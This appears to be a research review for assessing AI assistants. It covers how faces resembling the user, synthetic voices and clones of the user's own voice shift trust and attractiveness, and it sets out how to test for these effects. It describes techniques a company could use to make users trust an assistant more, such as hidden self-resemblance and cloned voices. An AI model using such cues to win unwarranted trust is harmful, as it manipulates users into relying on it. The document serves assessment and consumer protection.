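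A face's resemblance to the viewer affects its perceived trustworthiness and sexual attractiveness differently. The University of Aberdeen's *Trustworthy not lustworthy* describes an experiment in which DeBruine showed 66 male and 78 female students pairs of faces, one subtly resembling the student and the other resembling someone else. Most students picked the lookalike as the more trustworthy, and none noticed the resemblance. According to DeBruine's thesis, the faces were all of the other sex, and resemblance made them less attractive for a short-term relationship, such as a one-night stand, but made no difference for a long-term one. In a separate experiment, resemblance made faces of the participant's own sex more attractive.

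### Candidates, strangers and partners who keep their word

Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, tested the idea in politics. In three studies, they made candidates' faces subtly resemble those of more than 1,000 American voters. The first study used Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, who had run for governor of Florida, the second used George Bush and John Kerry, and the third used a mix of well-known and lesser-known politicians who might have run for president in 2008. They concluded that voters base their decisions partly on facial similarity, even in high-profile elections.

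According to Stanford University, resemblance mainly swayed voters who didn't know the candidates well or didn't fully share their positions or party, and none of those voters could tell that they were looking at a blend. This fits the trust games in which a partner's record greatly weakened the effect of a face. Giang and colleagues are more sceptical, noting that only one experiment in this line of work found an overall effect on political preference, while the others found effects in particular groups that did not reliably recur. A new user of an assistant is like a voter who knows little about a candidate, but the political evidence is too uneven to say how much trust a lookalike avatar would gain.

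All of these experiments used artificial blends, which people don't encounter in real life, so researchers in Japan tested natural resemblance. They asked 30 students to imagine trusting 200 strangers with their money and to rate each face on a seven-point scale. A face-recognition network turned every face into an embedding of 512 numbers, and the researchers used the distance between two embeddings to measure how different the faces were.

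For strangers of the rater's own sex, each extra unit of distance lowered the rating by 0.36 points, but there was no relationship for strangers of the other sex. Even among same-sex faces, resemblance explained only about 0.3% of the variation in ratings, and moving a face half a unit closer to the rater's would raise its rating by less than 0.2 points. Resemblance and ratings were not significantly related when the researchers used a different face-recognition network, or when they used the original type of network on uncropped photographs. The researchers also treated all 6,000 ratings as independent although they came from 30 people, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

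Trust can also change how much resemblance people see. Farmer and colleagues had 59 people play two trust games, risking up to £2.50 on a different partner each time. The money was tripled, and one partner returned 70% of it while the other returned 10%. Before and after the games, the researchers showed participants morphs of their own face and the partner's, and measured the percentage of the partner's face at which they saw both people equally. Afterwards, that percentage was 48.9% for the generous partner and 46.0% for the other. A morph could therefore contain more of the generous partner's face before participants stopped calling it their own.

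The difference is only about three percentage points, but it shows a problem with asking experienced users whether an avatar looks like them. If those who say yes also trust it more, an assessor can't tell whether the trust or the perceived resemblance came first, because an assistant might come to look more like them after it has been helpful.

### The Düsseldorf experiment

The strongest evidence against a general effect comes from a study by Giang and colleagues in Düsseldorf. They analysed data from 58 students, each of whom played an investment game with 40 partners of the same sex. Twenty partners had faces morphed from the student's own, and 20 had faces morphed from another participant's. For each partner, the student invested 15 or 30 cents. A cooperative partner invested the same amount, while a cheat invested nothing. The experimenters added a third to the total and split it equally,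 so a student who invested 30 cents gained 10 from a cooperator and lost 10 to a cheat.

Students invested no more when the partner resembled them (p = 0.87), even in the first few rounds. They didn't like the resembling faces significantly more either. In a surprise memory test, students who recognised a face but had forgotten how that partner behaved were no more likely to guess that the partner had cooperated if the face resembled their own.

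A weak manipulation can't easily explain these results. Before the main experiment, the researchers asked outsiders to judge how closely pairs of faces were related. They excluded raters who recognised someone, and the remaining 16 thought the students and their morphs were more closely related than real parents and children. The game was also sensitive enough to show an effect of faces, because in an earlier experiment with the same method, people invested more in partners who smiled or had likeable faces. The main experiment had a 95% chance of detecting a moderate effect, though it could have missed a small one.

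Giang and colleagues think that other experiments found effects because they removed nearly every other cue people could use. In DeBruine's experiments on trustworthiness ratings, participants chose between near-identical faces shown side by side, with resemblance as the main difference between them. A tiny preference can decide such a choice. But if resemblance added 0.05 points to a face's rating, ordinary differences between faces, which were about half a point in the Zurich trust game, would outweigh it.

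This explanation fits DeBruine's trust game less well, because participants saw individual strangers rather than choosing between two versions of one face. But the game had 24 participants and only eight photographs, and its result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. The Düsseldorf result is probably the better guide to an assistant with a single fixed face. If users pick a face from a menu of similar ones, a slight preference for their own features could influence the choice, as it could in DeBruine's side-by-side comparisons.

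### Computer agents that resemble their users

*Collaborating with my Doppelgänger* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which people preferred an on-screen assistant with their own facial features and felt more connected to it. Later work suggests that the degree of resemblance matters. *Investigating Effects of Facial Self-Similarity Levels on the Impression of Virtual Agents* (Niwa, Masai and colleagues, 2023) compared four AI agents whose faces resembled the user to different degrees. Users felt closest to faces with a slight but not obvious resemblance and found these the most attractive. They also found such agents more trustworthy for everyday, non-serious decisions. The paper reports no similar gain for serious decisions, where misplaced trust would do the most harm.

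An obvious likeness can be unpleasant. Guo and colleagues asked 25 people to solve jigsaw puzzles in virtual reality with a partner that sometimes had the participant's face. The partner introduced itself by the participant's name. People found the partner eerier when it had their face (a mean score of 4.67, compared with 3.84). They also found it slightly more intelligent (5.82, compared with 5.67), but did not like it significantly more. The partner always put its pieces in the right place, and the researchers did not measure trust.

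Part of the eeriness might come from how Guo and colleagues made the characters. They built the doubles from photographs with one program and took the ordinary characters from a ready-made Microsoft library, so the two differed in more than resemblance. *I don't like my avatar* (2025) largely avoids this problem by having participants judge doubles of themselves, acquaintances and strangers. The participants were consistently most critical of their own doubles, especially realistic ones.

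A company that wanted to exploit self-resemblance would therefore do better to hide the resemblance. A Muse user who asks for an avatar with their own face might trust it less. Zhu and Choi (2025) gave a conference talk, *Me, Myself, and AI*, on self-resembling faces and voices in intelligent agents, but they do not seem to have published full results.

### Kinship, familiarity or liking for oneself

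Evolutionary psychologists explain the effect by kinship. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection can favour helping a relative at a cost to oneself if

r > c/b

where r is how closely the two are related, c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the relative. Relatedness is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins. Helping at a cost of 1 to give a benefit of 3 pays when r is above a third, so it pays for siblings but not for cousins. If people in the past could recognise relatives partly by their faces, selection might have left them with a tendency to trust faces like their own.

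DeBruine applied this reasoning to her game. If u is the chance that the second player will be unselfish, trusting pays for the first player when

r > (1 − 2u)/(2 − u)

With a stranger (r = 0), trusting is worthwhile only if the probability that the partner is unselfish, u, is above 0.5. With a cousin, u must be above 0.4, and with a sibling, any chance is enough. For the second player, being unselfish is worthwhile only if r is greater than 0.5, the value for full siblings. The theory therefore predicts what DeBruine found, a rise in trust without a rise in generosity. But the same pattern would appear if people expected a lookalike to be nicer, for whatever reason, because they would trust the partner more but have no new reason to give money away themselves.

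DeBruine's findings on sexual attractiveness are better evidence for the kinship explanation. Mating with close relatives raises the risk of genetic disorders in offspring, so the theory predicts that resemblance should make someone of the other sex more trustworthy but less sexually attractive. The main rival explanation is familiarity. People see their own faces often and tend to like what they have seen before, so under this explanation resemblance should increase both trustworthiness and attractiveness.

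Other evidence fits the kinship explanation less well. Outsiders thought the Düsseldorf morphs looked like participants' close relatives, but participants did not trust them more. Giang and colleagues also question whether people would have needed to evolve a way to recognize kin by facial resemblance. Growing up together is a much stronger sign of kinship than looks, and men in Western societies are wrong about which children are theirs in only about 1% of cases. Facial resemblance should matter most when a man doubts that a child is his, yet DeBruine found that it affected men's willingness to invest in children no more than women's. Kinship could still matter in ways the Düsseldorf game missed, because people may help relatives without expecting anything back. Giang and colleagues suggest testing this with a game in which one player gives money away.

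Familiarity may not explain how people respond to faces that resemble their own. In Düsseldorf, students remembered faces that resembled them better than other faces, with recognition scores of 0.44 and 0.37, but they didn't like or trust them more. Finke and colleagues tested familiarity more directly by comparing morphs of participants with morphs of famous people. They played sudden bursts of noise while people looked at the faces and measured how strongly they blinked. Self-resemblance changed the blink when the noise came 300 milliseconds after the face appeared, but resemblance to a famous person did not. People seem to process their own features differently from merely familiar ones, but the study didn't measure whether they would take advice from a face like their own.

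The effect might also arise because people like themselves. Most people have a flattering view of their own character, and they may extend it to anyone who looks like them. This would explain why players come to see a generous partner as looking more like them, although Farmer and colleagues interpret that result as a sign of kinship. It also predicts a smaller or reversed effect among people who dislike their own appearance, and the harsh judgments of realistic doubles seem to support that prediction. It does not easily explain why self-resemblance reduces sexual attractiveness.

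None of the three explanations accounts for all the results. The kinship explanation has the strongest single piece of evidence, but the Düsseldorf experiment suggests that the effect on behaviour is usually small, whatever its cause. To find out which users are most susceptible, an assessor could record how users feel about their own looks before the test, since only the self-liking explanation clearly predicts who the most susceptible users are.

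### Controls for a resemblance test

The comparison face should be a morph of another participant. Blending two faces tends to make them look more average and more attractive, so a self-resembling morph could score higher than an unaltered photograph even if resemblance had no effect. Giang and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing participants and showing each person morphs of themselves and of their partner.

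Pairing also cancels out differences in looks between the two people. Suppose other people rate Anna's morphs 0.5 points higher than Beth's, and a morph's resemblance to its rater adds 0.2 points. Anna will rate her own morphs 0.7 points higher than Beth's, while Beth will rate hers 0.3 points lower than Anna's. The average of 0.7 and −0.3 is 0.2, the effect of resemblance. With comparison faces made from people outside the study, like those in *No increased inbreeding avoidance during the ovulatory phase of the menstrual cycle*, differences in looks don't cancel out this way unless a control group also rates all the faces.

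Paired participants should have the same sex and ethnicity and be close in age. Otherwise the self-resembling face will also differ from the comparison face in these traits, and the test may measure a preference for the user's own group or for younger faces. For an avatar of the other sex, the tester should use transforms for both faces. Participants should pose with a neutral expression, in the same light, and without glasses, make-up or piercings, because differences in these can carry over into the morph.

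Each participant should see morphs with several strangers, since one stranger's face might suit some people's features better than others'. A test needs about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between a person's responses to the two kinds of face. It should measure a choice with consequences. The tester should fix the degree of resemblance before participants use the assistant, because their experience with it can change how similar its face looks to their own.

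At the end, the tester has to find out which participants recognised themselves. The tester should first ask an open question, such as whether they noticed anything unusual about the faces, because asking directly about resemblance would prompt people to claim that they had noticed it. Giang and colleagues excluded the two students who recognised themselves, along with their partners, which kept the pairs balanced. For a product test, it makes sense to report results both with and without the participants who recognised themselves. The results without them show whether hidden resemblance works, but some users of a deployed avatar will also recognise their own face in it.

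## Rating how attractive and trustworthy a synthetic voice sounds

People who talk to an assistant by phone or through a smart speaker hear a voice but see no face. Most research on voices, like most research on faces, relies on ratings, and little of it tests whether a voice changes how people act.

### What listeners hear

Pitch, or how high a voice sounds, depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, put the average at 100 to 120 vibrations a second (hertz) for men and 200 to 240 for women. Pitch also varies within a word or sentence. English speakers usually produce four to six syllables a second, and faster speakers tend to seem more competent and trustworthy.

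Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two voices when pitch and loudness are the same. It comes partly from formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth. A longer vocal tract brings the formants closer together, so their spacing is a clue to the speaker's size. Timbre also depends on how much noise accompanies the regular vibration of the vocal folds. Researchers measure this with the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which is high for a smooth voice and low for a rough one.

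A breathy voice lets some air escape without vibrating. *Human Vocal Attractiveness as Signaled by Body Size Projection* (2013) found that breathiness made both male and female voices more attractive. Its experiments were small, though. In the first, ten young men judged one woman's recordings of "Good luck with your exams".

Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues reviewed research on how vocal cues affect perceived trustworthiness. Taken together, studies of pitch alone were inconclusive, while studies that combined several cues and considered the situation had more consistent results. There is probably no single pitch that makes an assistant sound trustworthy.

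### Judgments of a single "hello"

McAleer, Todorov and Belin (2014, *How Do You Say 'Hello'?*) recorded 64 Scottish speakers reading a passage in a neutral tone and extracted the word "hello", which lasted about 390 milliseconds. They asked 320 people to rate the clips from 1 to 9. Each person rated only one of ten traits, so rating a speaker on one trait couldn't affect the same person's rating on another.

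Ratings of voices had almost the same structure as ratings of faces. Valence and dominance together accounted for 88% of the variation. As with faces, perceived trustworthiness was close to general liking, correlating with likeability at 0.93 for men's voices and 0.85 for women's.

Men's voices scored higher on valence when they were higher-pitched and rougher, and higher on dominance when they were lower-pitched. Women's voices scored higher on valence when they were rougher and covered a wider range of pitch. McAleer and colleagues also link valence in women's voices to a pitch that rises between the two vowels, but their regression gives a negative weight to the difference between the final and initial pitch, so it is unclear whether a rising or falling pitch raises valence. These cues explained 49% of the variation in valence for men's voices and 68% for women's. Both figures would probably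 be lower for new voices, because the researchers selected the cues from eight candidates using only 32 voices of each sex.

A company could use such findings to design a voice. *The sound of trustworthiness* describes altering the acoustics of "hello" to change how trustworthy it sounds, using averages of eight voices, and suggests customer service as an application. It is unclear how well the method would work on longer speech, but there is some reason to expect it to carry over. In *Judgements of a speaker's personality are correlated across differing content*, Mahrholz, Belin and McAleer (2018) found that impressions of a speaker from one word correlate with impressions from a sentence.

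### How quickly an impression forms

Listeners judge dominance faster than trustworthiness or attractiveness. Lavan (2023), in *The Time Course of Person Perception From Voices*, played 618 people in Britain recordings of 100 speakers holding the vowel "ah". The clips lasted between 25 and 800 milliseconds, and each listener heard only one length. Lavan took agreement between listeners as evidence that they had formed an impression. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement on dominance was above 0.81 even at 25 milliseconds. Agreement on trustworthiness rose from 0.64 at 25 milliseconds to 0.78 at 800, and agreement on attractiveness rose from 0.48 to 0.90.

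The result for dominance partly reflects how quickly people recognise a speaker's sex. Male voices usually sound more dominant than female voices, so listeners who can tell the two apart will agree about dominance across a mixed set. When Lavan analysed women's voices separately, agreement on dominance grew gradually, as it did for the other traits. Very short clips are also a strange test of person perception. According to *Autistic adults form first impressions from voices in similar ways*, people are less likely to hear a clip under 50 milliseconds as a human voice.

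The longest clip lasted 800 milliseconds, so impressions may keep changing after that. Still, an assistant's greeting is long enough for a user to form an opinion of its character before it gives any advice.

### Attractive voices and trustworthy voices

The most attractive voice in a set may not be the most trustworthy, particularly if it is male. In the "hello" study, the attractiveness of men's voices correlated with dominance at 0.72 but did not correlate significantly with valence. For women's voices, attractiveness correlated with valence at 0.74 and with dominance at −0.45. A company that picked its most attractive male voice could therefore get one that sounds dominant but that people trust no more than the others.

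The best-known way to make a voice attractive is to blend many voices. *An average voice is beautiful, say scientists* (Medical Xpress, 2010) describes an experiment by Bruckert and colleagues in Glasgow, who merged recordings of 32 men and 32 women into blends of two, four, eight, 16 and 32 voices. In most cases, the 25 listeners found the blends more attractive than the originals, and larger blends more attractive than smaller ones. The researchers suggested that this happens because blending smooths out irregularities and brings pitch and timbre closer to the average. When they tested these effects separately, smoothing a voice and moving its pitch closer to the average each made it more attractive.

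Smoothness may also affect attractiveness and trustworthiness differently, since McAleer and colleagues found higher valence in rougher voices. But Bruckert's recordings were brief vowels, and Pascal Belin, one of the researchers, warned against generalising from them to realistic speech.

Ostrega, Shiramizu and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence that averaging voices influences attractiveness*, repeated the test with a real word, using the same blending method on 64 recordings of "hi", and found no evidence that blending made voices more attractive. Each doubling of the number of voices made the result sound less distinctive, by 0.19 standard deviations, so listeners could hear the blending. But among the 99 people who rated attractiveness, each doubling changed the ratings by only −0.004 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.021. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval,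 a blend of 32 voices would gain less than 0.2 standard deviations over a single voice. Listeners did find lower-pitched men and higher-pitched women more attractive.

Studies of unblended voices also provide evidence that average voices are more attractive. *Attractiveness and distinctiveness between speakers' voices in naturalistic speech and their faces* reports that less distinctive voices were more attractive, with correlations of −0.59 for sentences and −0.46 for vowels when speakers were not imitating a model. These correlations don't show that averaging helps, because a harsh or strained voice is both unusual and unpleasant. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, found that average voices did not sound more trustworthy or likeable to listeners, although voices similar to the listener's own did.

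People tend to credit speakers who have attractive voices with other virtues, which psychologists call the "what sounds beautiful is good" stereotype. *Vocal Attractiveness Matters* cites research in which people with attractive voices seemed more likeable and dominant, and men with attractive voices were more popular with voters. *How Personality Traits Affect the Perception of Facial and Vocal Attractiveness* explains that people also find someone more attractive if they believe the person has a good character. Users who have had months of good advice from an assistant may like its voice for that reason, so an assessor should collect voice ratings from people who have never used the assistant.

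### Human and synthetic voices compared

*Attractive synthetic voices* (Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri, 2025), a study at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt, compared the voices of four actors with four synthetic voices from two commercial services. Each group had two male and two female voices. Every voice said "Kids are talking by the door" in neutral, happy, sad and angry tones.

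An online sample of 75 Americans heard all 32 clips without being told that some were synthetic. They rated each voice's attractiveness and how much they would like to interact with "this person", both from 1 to 7, and chose the emotion they heard. After that, the researchers asked them to sort the clips into human and AI.

| | Human voices | Synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness (95% confidence interval) | 4.28 (3.81–4.74) | 3.45 (2.97–3.92) |
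| Willingness to interact (95% confidence interval) | 4.10 (3.69–4.52) | 3.49 (3.06–3.91) |
| Listeners correctly identified the type of voice | 85.6% | 55.2% |
| Listeners correctly identified the emotion | 67% | 51.8% |

Listeners mistook the synthetic clips for human 45% of the time, most often when the voice sounded angry. Bruder and colleagues suggest that people still expect synthetic voices to sound unemotional. About three quarters of the listeners had suspected that some voices were synthetic, but they were no better at identifying them than the other listeners. Older listeners were less accurate with both human and synthetic voices.

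Listeners gave the highest ratings to voices that sounded happy, whether human or synthetic, and the lowest to voices that sounded sad or angry. The analysis grouped the clips by the emotion each listener heard, which was not always the one the speaker intended. Some listeners may have called a voice sad because they disliked it, so the size of the emotion effect is uncertain.

Listeners disagreed widely about which voices were attractive. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between them was 0.18 for attractiveness and 0.21 for willingness to interact. When they heard eight of the clips again, their agreement with their own earlier ratings was 0.71 and 0.77 respectively, so they weren't answering at random. The "hello" study reported a reliability of 0.93 for trustworthiness, but that figure is for the average rating of 28 listeners and implies a correlation of only about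 0.32 between any two of them. As with faces, a voice with a high average rating may have little appeal for a particular user.

The Frankfurt study measured ratings and a stated wish to interact. It included no question about trust and no decision that depended on the voice. The synthetic voices date from December 2022, so the gap in attractiveness may have narrowed since then. The human and synthetic voices also belonged to different speakers, so the gap could partly reflect who the speakers were.

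Voice cloning lets researchers compare human and synthetic versions of the same speaker's voice. In *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices?* (2025), 40 Chinese listeners rated recordings of eight people and their voice clones reading the same statements in a confident or doubtful tone. They rated the human versions 0.84 standard deviations higher on attractiveness and 0.60 higher on trustworthiness. A confident tone raised ratings for both versions. But the clones sounded less natural, faster and more nasal than the originals, so listeners may have rated them lower because of poor sound quality.

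Some researchers found that people judged some AI faces to be human more often than real faces. Voice clones have not shown this advantage over real voices, according to *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) reports that listeners' preferences in customer-service calls do not simply follow how human a voice sounds.

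### Tone, gender and perceived risk

*Building Trust Through Voice* (Pias, Freel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment on the tone of voice assistants, asked 335 people to imagine checking product reviews with an assistant. Each person heard one type of synthetic voice, which was male or female, younger or middle-aged, and emotional or neutral. The emotional voices read good reviews cheerfully and bad reviews in a sad or frustrated tone.

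Participants found positive and neutral tones more attractive than negative ones, and those who found a voice more attractive also rated the assistant as more trustworthy. Unlike in the Frankfurt study, a cheerful voice had no significant advantage over a neutral one. Some participants said a calm voice seemed more factual, and sounding factual may matter more for a product review than for a sentence about children at a door.

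Pias and colleagues conclude that tone affects trust by making the voice attractive. But they measured only ratings, and the same people rated both attractiveness and trustworthiness after hearing the same voice, so trust could just as well have made the voice seem attractive. They found no significant effect of the voice's gender or age. The estimated effect was 0.10 for gender, with a standard error of 0.06, and 0.18 for tone, so gender could still have a modest effect.

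An assistant's apparent gender may matter only for some tasks. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) cites experiments from the 1990s in which people credited computers with stereotypically male or female expertise because of their synthetic voices. In *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI*, Videira and DeAndrea (2026) had people rate the competence, trustworthiness and goodwill of assistants that appeared male or female and performed a stereotypically masculine or feminine task. Assistants that seemed very feminine got the highest ratings on feminine tasks and the lowest on masculine ones, while the task made no difference for assistants that seemed masculine. If the same holds for voices, a female voice could score higher or lower than a male one in a test that uses only one task, depending on the task chosen.

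Listeners may also judge the same vocal quality differently in men and women. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026) cites a study of human speech in which a creaky voice lowered ratings of women on some traits, and listeners rated smiling voices higher in women than in men.

A humanlike voice might make people worry less about security. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (KU News, 2026) describes a survey of 277 users of AI voice assistants by Andrew Chen's team at the University of Kansas. People who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and had less intention of giving it up. Humanlike qualities had no direct link to perceived risk.

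The data don't fully support the headline, because the survey measured perceptions and intentions, not whether users gave the assistant more sensitive information. Chen's team also did not assign voices at random, so people who already enjoyed their assistants may have come to think of them as more human. The result is a good reason to ask about perceived risk in a voice test, but an assessor would need an experiment to find out whether the voice itself lowers perceived risk.

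### Running a voice test

Every voice should say the same words. In the experiment by Pias and colleagues, cheerful voices read only good reviews and gloomy voices only bad ones, so comparing the two tones directly also means comparing different texts. If a product such as Muse changes its words along with the voice, the tester may have to record many replies and keep only those with identical transcripts. Sentences from the assistant's real work are better than a neutral phrase because the task can change the ratings.

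The clips should also be equally loud. Bruder and colleagues set all of theirs to −14 LUFS. LUFS measures perceived loudness, so matching it works better than matching the highest peaks. They also removed the breaths at the start of the human recordings, since the synthetic clips had none. Accent needs the same care because listeners readily assign a race and a region to synthetic voices, and *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) notes that this affects how credible, warm and competent the voices seem.

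Four voices of each type are too few for a general claim about synthetic voices. If voices differ as much as the faces in the Zurich trust game did, the difference between two groups of four would have a standard error of about 0.31 points. As with faces, the best comparison for a deployed voice is with others that the company could have used, and Muse alone offers hundreds. Rating the face can't replace rating the voice, because the attractiveness of people's faces and voices seems to be uncorrelated.

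A listener who hears a click, a mispronounced name or a metallic echo may give a voice a low rating for trustworthiness without having formed any view of the speaker's honesty. This makes it easy to mistake a reaction to poor sound for a judgment of character. Speech engineers often use the mean opinion score, an average rating of quality or naturalness. A high score is not evidence that people trust a voice, though a company may present it that way. The average also hides disagreement between listeners.

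Researchers can separate the two by deliberately degrading a human recording. Suppose a synthetic voice scores 0.6 points below a clean recording of the person it copies, and adding similar noise and compression to the human recording lowers its score by 0.4 points. Sound quality would then explain about two thirds of the gap. One group of listeners should rate sound quality and another trustworthiness, for the same reason that McAleer and colleagues had each person rate only one trait.

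Voices may need more raters than faces. If listeners agree on attractiveness as much as Bruder and colleagues found, the average ratings of two groups of 30 listeners would correlate at about 0.87. Each group would need about 46 listeners to reach the 0.91 that 30 raters can achieve for faces. Including clips that tell listeners which number to select, as Lavan did, also helps catch people who have stopped listening or turned the sound off.

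## Testing cloned voices and likenesses of people the user knows

A few seconds of recorded speech are enough to make a voice clone, a synthetic copy of someone's voice. People supply such recordings whenever they talk to an assistant, so the company behind it could have it answer them in their own voices. With recordings from elsewhere, the company could also give the assistant the voice of someone they know, such as a teacher or a singer.

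### Playing for money against one's own voice

The best evidence on own-voice clones comes from three American business researchers, Schanke, Burtch and Ray. *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, a 2022 conference paper, reported their first results, and *Digital Lyrebirds*, a later journal article, extended them.

Participants in the United States and Canada phoned a free number and read a consent statement aloud. For those who would hear a clone, a server passed the recording through three models. The first turned it into an embedding. The second combined the embedding with a written message to produce a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time. The third turned the spectrogram into sound. Participants then went to a website and played a version of the trust game with a partner who had sent them a message.

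According to Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review new research, the participant has $1.25 and can keep it or send it to the partner. A partner who receives the money can either keep everything or roll a die. Keeping everything leaves the partner with $3.50 and the participant with nothing. If the partner rolls, the partner gets $2.50 and the participant gets $3.50, or nothing if the die shows 1.

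If the partner rolls, the participant has a 5/6 chance of $3.50, which is worth about $2.92 on average. If q is the probability that the partner rolls, sending the money pays on average when

q · 5/6 · $3.50 > $1.25

which means that q must be above 3/7, or about 43%. Someone who dislikes risk would want a higher probability than that.

The partner was always a computer program, and it always rolled. The researchers took its messages, mostly promises to roll, from an earlier experiment between people. In the conference version, each of the 1,118 participants received either no message, a text message, a message in a default male computer voice or a message in a clone of their own voice. The researchers also told some of them that the partner was an AI.

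Overall, 75.4% of participants sent the money. The paper compares the four types of message in odds, and the shares below follow from those odds and the overall rate. (The intercept printed with the odds would put the clone at 53%, which doesn't fit the paper's other figures and is probably a misprint.)

| Message | Participants | Share who sent the money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 567 | about 68% |
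| Default computer voice | 215 | about 79% |
| Text | 109 | about 83% |
| Clone of the participant's voice | 227 | about 86% |

Participants trusted a partner with a cloned voice about seven percentage points more often than one with the default voice, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 14. The highest rate of trust, 89.5%, was among people who heard their own voice and knew that the partner was an AI. This group trusted significantly more than those who heard the default voice, but the p-value rose to between 0.05 and 0.1 when Schanke and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

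The clone did no better than a text message, so part of its advantage over the default voice may be that the default voice put people off. The default voice was male, and a little under half of the participants were women, so for them the two voices differed in sex as well as in resemblance.

A follow-up experiment with 666 people added a third voice, drawn at random from a public collection of recordings. The researchers measured pitch and three kinds of roughness in each participant's voice and in the voice that participant heard. The more similar the two voices were on these measures, the more likely the participant was to send the money. But pitch is the most obvious difference between men's and women's voices, so people may have responded to a partner of their own sex rather than to a voice like their own.

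The journal article reports the same main result for clones and adds that the effect grows with audio clarity and quality. The phone recordings made the early clones sound rough, so clones made from good microphone recordings with a current model could have a larger effect than the seven points found in 2022.

In this game the clone helped people, because the partner always rolled. Sending the money earned $1.67 more on average than keeping it, so the seven extra senders in every 100 gained about $12 in total. If the partner had always kept the money, those seven would have lost $8.75. Participants played only once, so they couldn't learn which kind of partner they had.

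Schanke has described a variation that comes closer to measuring overreliance. The researchers told some participants that the other party was untrustworthy, but these participants were still more willing to trust it when it spoke in their own voice, according to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *How AI-powered chatbots can make or break consumer trust*. If the effect is large, a warning about an assistant's errors may not be enough to offset the effect of its voice.

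### Telling people that the partner is an AI

The journal version used a 2 × 2 design. Participants heard either a random voice or a clone of their own, and the researchers told them their partner was either another player or an AI agent. Being told that the partner was an AI had no detectable effect on trust, and there was no evidence that it weakened the effect of the clone.

The finding that disclosure didn't lower overall trust is better supported than the finding that it didn't weaken the clone's effect. In the conference version, about 75% of people sent the money whether or not they knew about the AI, with a margin of error of roughly five points on the difference. That rules out a large overall drop in trust. Testing whether disclosure weakens the clone's effect requires comparing the clone's advantage among people who knew with its advantage among people who didn't. With about 110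 people in each voice condition, the margin of error on that comparison is about 14 points, twice the clone's advantage, so disclosure could have removed most of the effect without the experiment detecting it.

Schanke and colleagues also suspect that many participants had already guessed that the voice was an AI's. A rough synthetic voice is easy to recognize, so telling people that it belongs to an AI adds little. They contrast their result with a field experiment in China in which a voice agent phoned a lender's customers and offered to renew their loans. Telling customers that the caller was a machine cut renewals by 79.7%. Those voices were more realistic, so the disclosure probably surprised customers. It could also surprise people who hear good clones today, at least when they expect to be talking to a human.

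People who open an assistant such as Muse already know that it is an AI, but they may not know that its voice is a copy of theirs. Eyal Zamir, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, points out that the researchers disclosed the bot but not the cloning, and that disclosing the cloning might have made a difference. A product test should therefore include a group who are told, before they decide anything, that the voice was cloned from their own. Comparing them with people who hear their cloned voice without being told would show how much the effect depends on users not knowing.

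### Timbre as a list of numbers

A voice can also resemble a listener's without being a clone. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, has studied whether people are more easily persuaded by speakers whose timbre is close to their own. In the 2023 dissertation *A Threat or a Promise?*, Hyun measured timbre with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a standard tool in speech recognition.

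To calculate them, software cuts a recording into frames of about 25 milliseconds and measures how much energy each frame has at each frequency. It then groups the frequencies into bands. The bands are narrow at the low end and wide at the high end, because people hear small differences between low frequencies better. They are equally spaced on the mel scale, which converts a frequency f in hertz like this:

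mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

Going from 100 to 200 hertz is a step of 133 mels, while going from 3,000 to 3,100 hertz is a step of only 30. The software takes the logarithm of the energy in each band and summarises the pattern across the bands. With K bands, and energy E_k in band k, the nth coefficient is

c_n = Σ log(E_k) · cos(πn(k − ½)/K)

where the sum runs over all the bands. The first coefficient is high when the low bands are stronger than the high ones. The second is high when both ends are stronger than the middle, and later coefficients describe finer detail. About a dozen of them capture the broad shape that the throat and mouth give to the sound, and they mostly leave out pitch, which appears as a much finer ripple. Averaging each coefficient over a recording gives one short list per speaker, and the distance between two lists measures how different the speakers' timbres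 are.

Hyun's article in the *Journal of Marketing Research* begins with *Shark Tank*, a television show in which entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money. According to the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous*, the analysis covered more than 7,000 pitches from 14 seasons and measured how similar the entrepreneurs sounded to the investors who backed them. The 7,000 figure probably counts each pitch once per investor, since a season has far fewer than 500 pitches. Investors and entrepreneurs with similar voices may also share a region, age or background, any of which could make a deal more likely.

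The second set of data came from the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Hyun had no recordings of backers, so she measured how close each campaigner's voice was to the average voice. Across the dissertation's 2,791 campaigns, campaigners with more average voices raised more money and succeeded more often. The link was weaker for campaigns that Kickstarter's staff had endorsed. This fits the trust games, where information about a partner reduced the effect of the partner's face.

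An average voice is a reasonable substitute for a similar one because it is closer to most listeners' own voices than a random speaker's voice is. If voices vary around the average with variance V, the mean squared distance from a listener's voice is V to the average voice and 2V to another random speaker's. But Jaggy and colleagues found that similar voices sounded more trustworthy and average voices did not. Recording quality might explain some of the Kickstarter result, because microphones and rooms also change the coefficients. A campaigner with a good microphone may have both a more typical recording and a better-made video.

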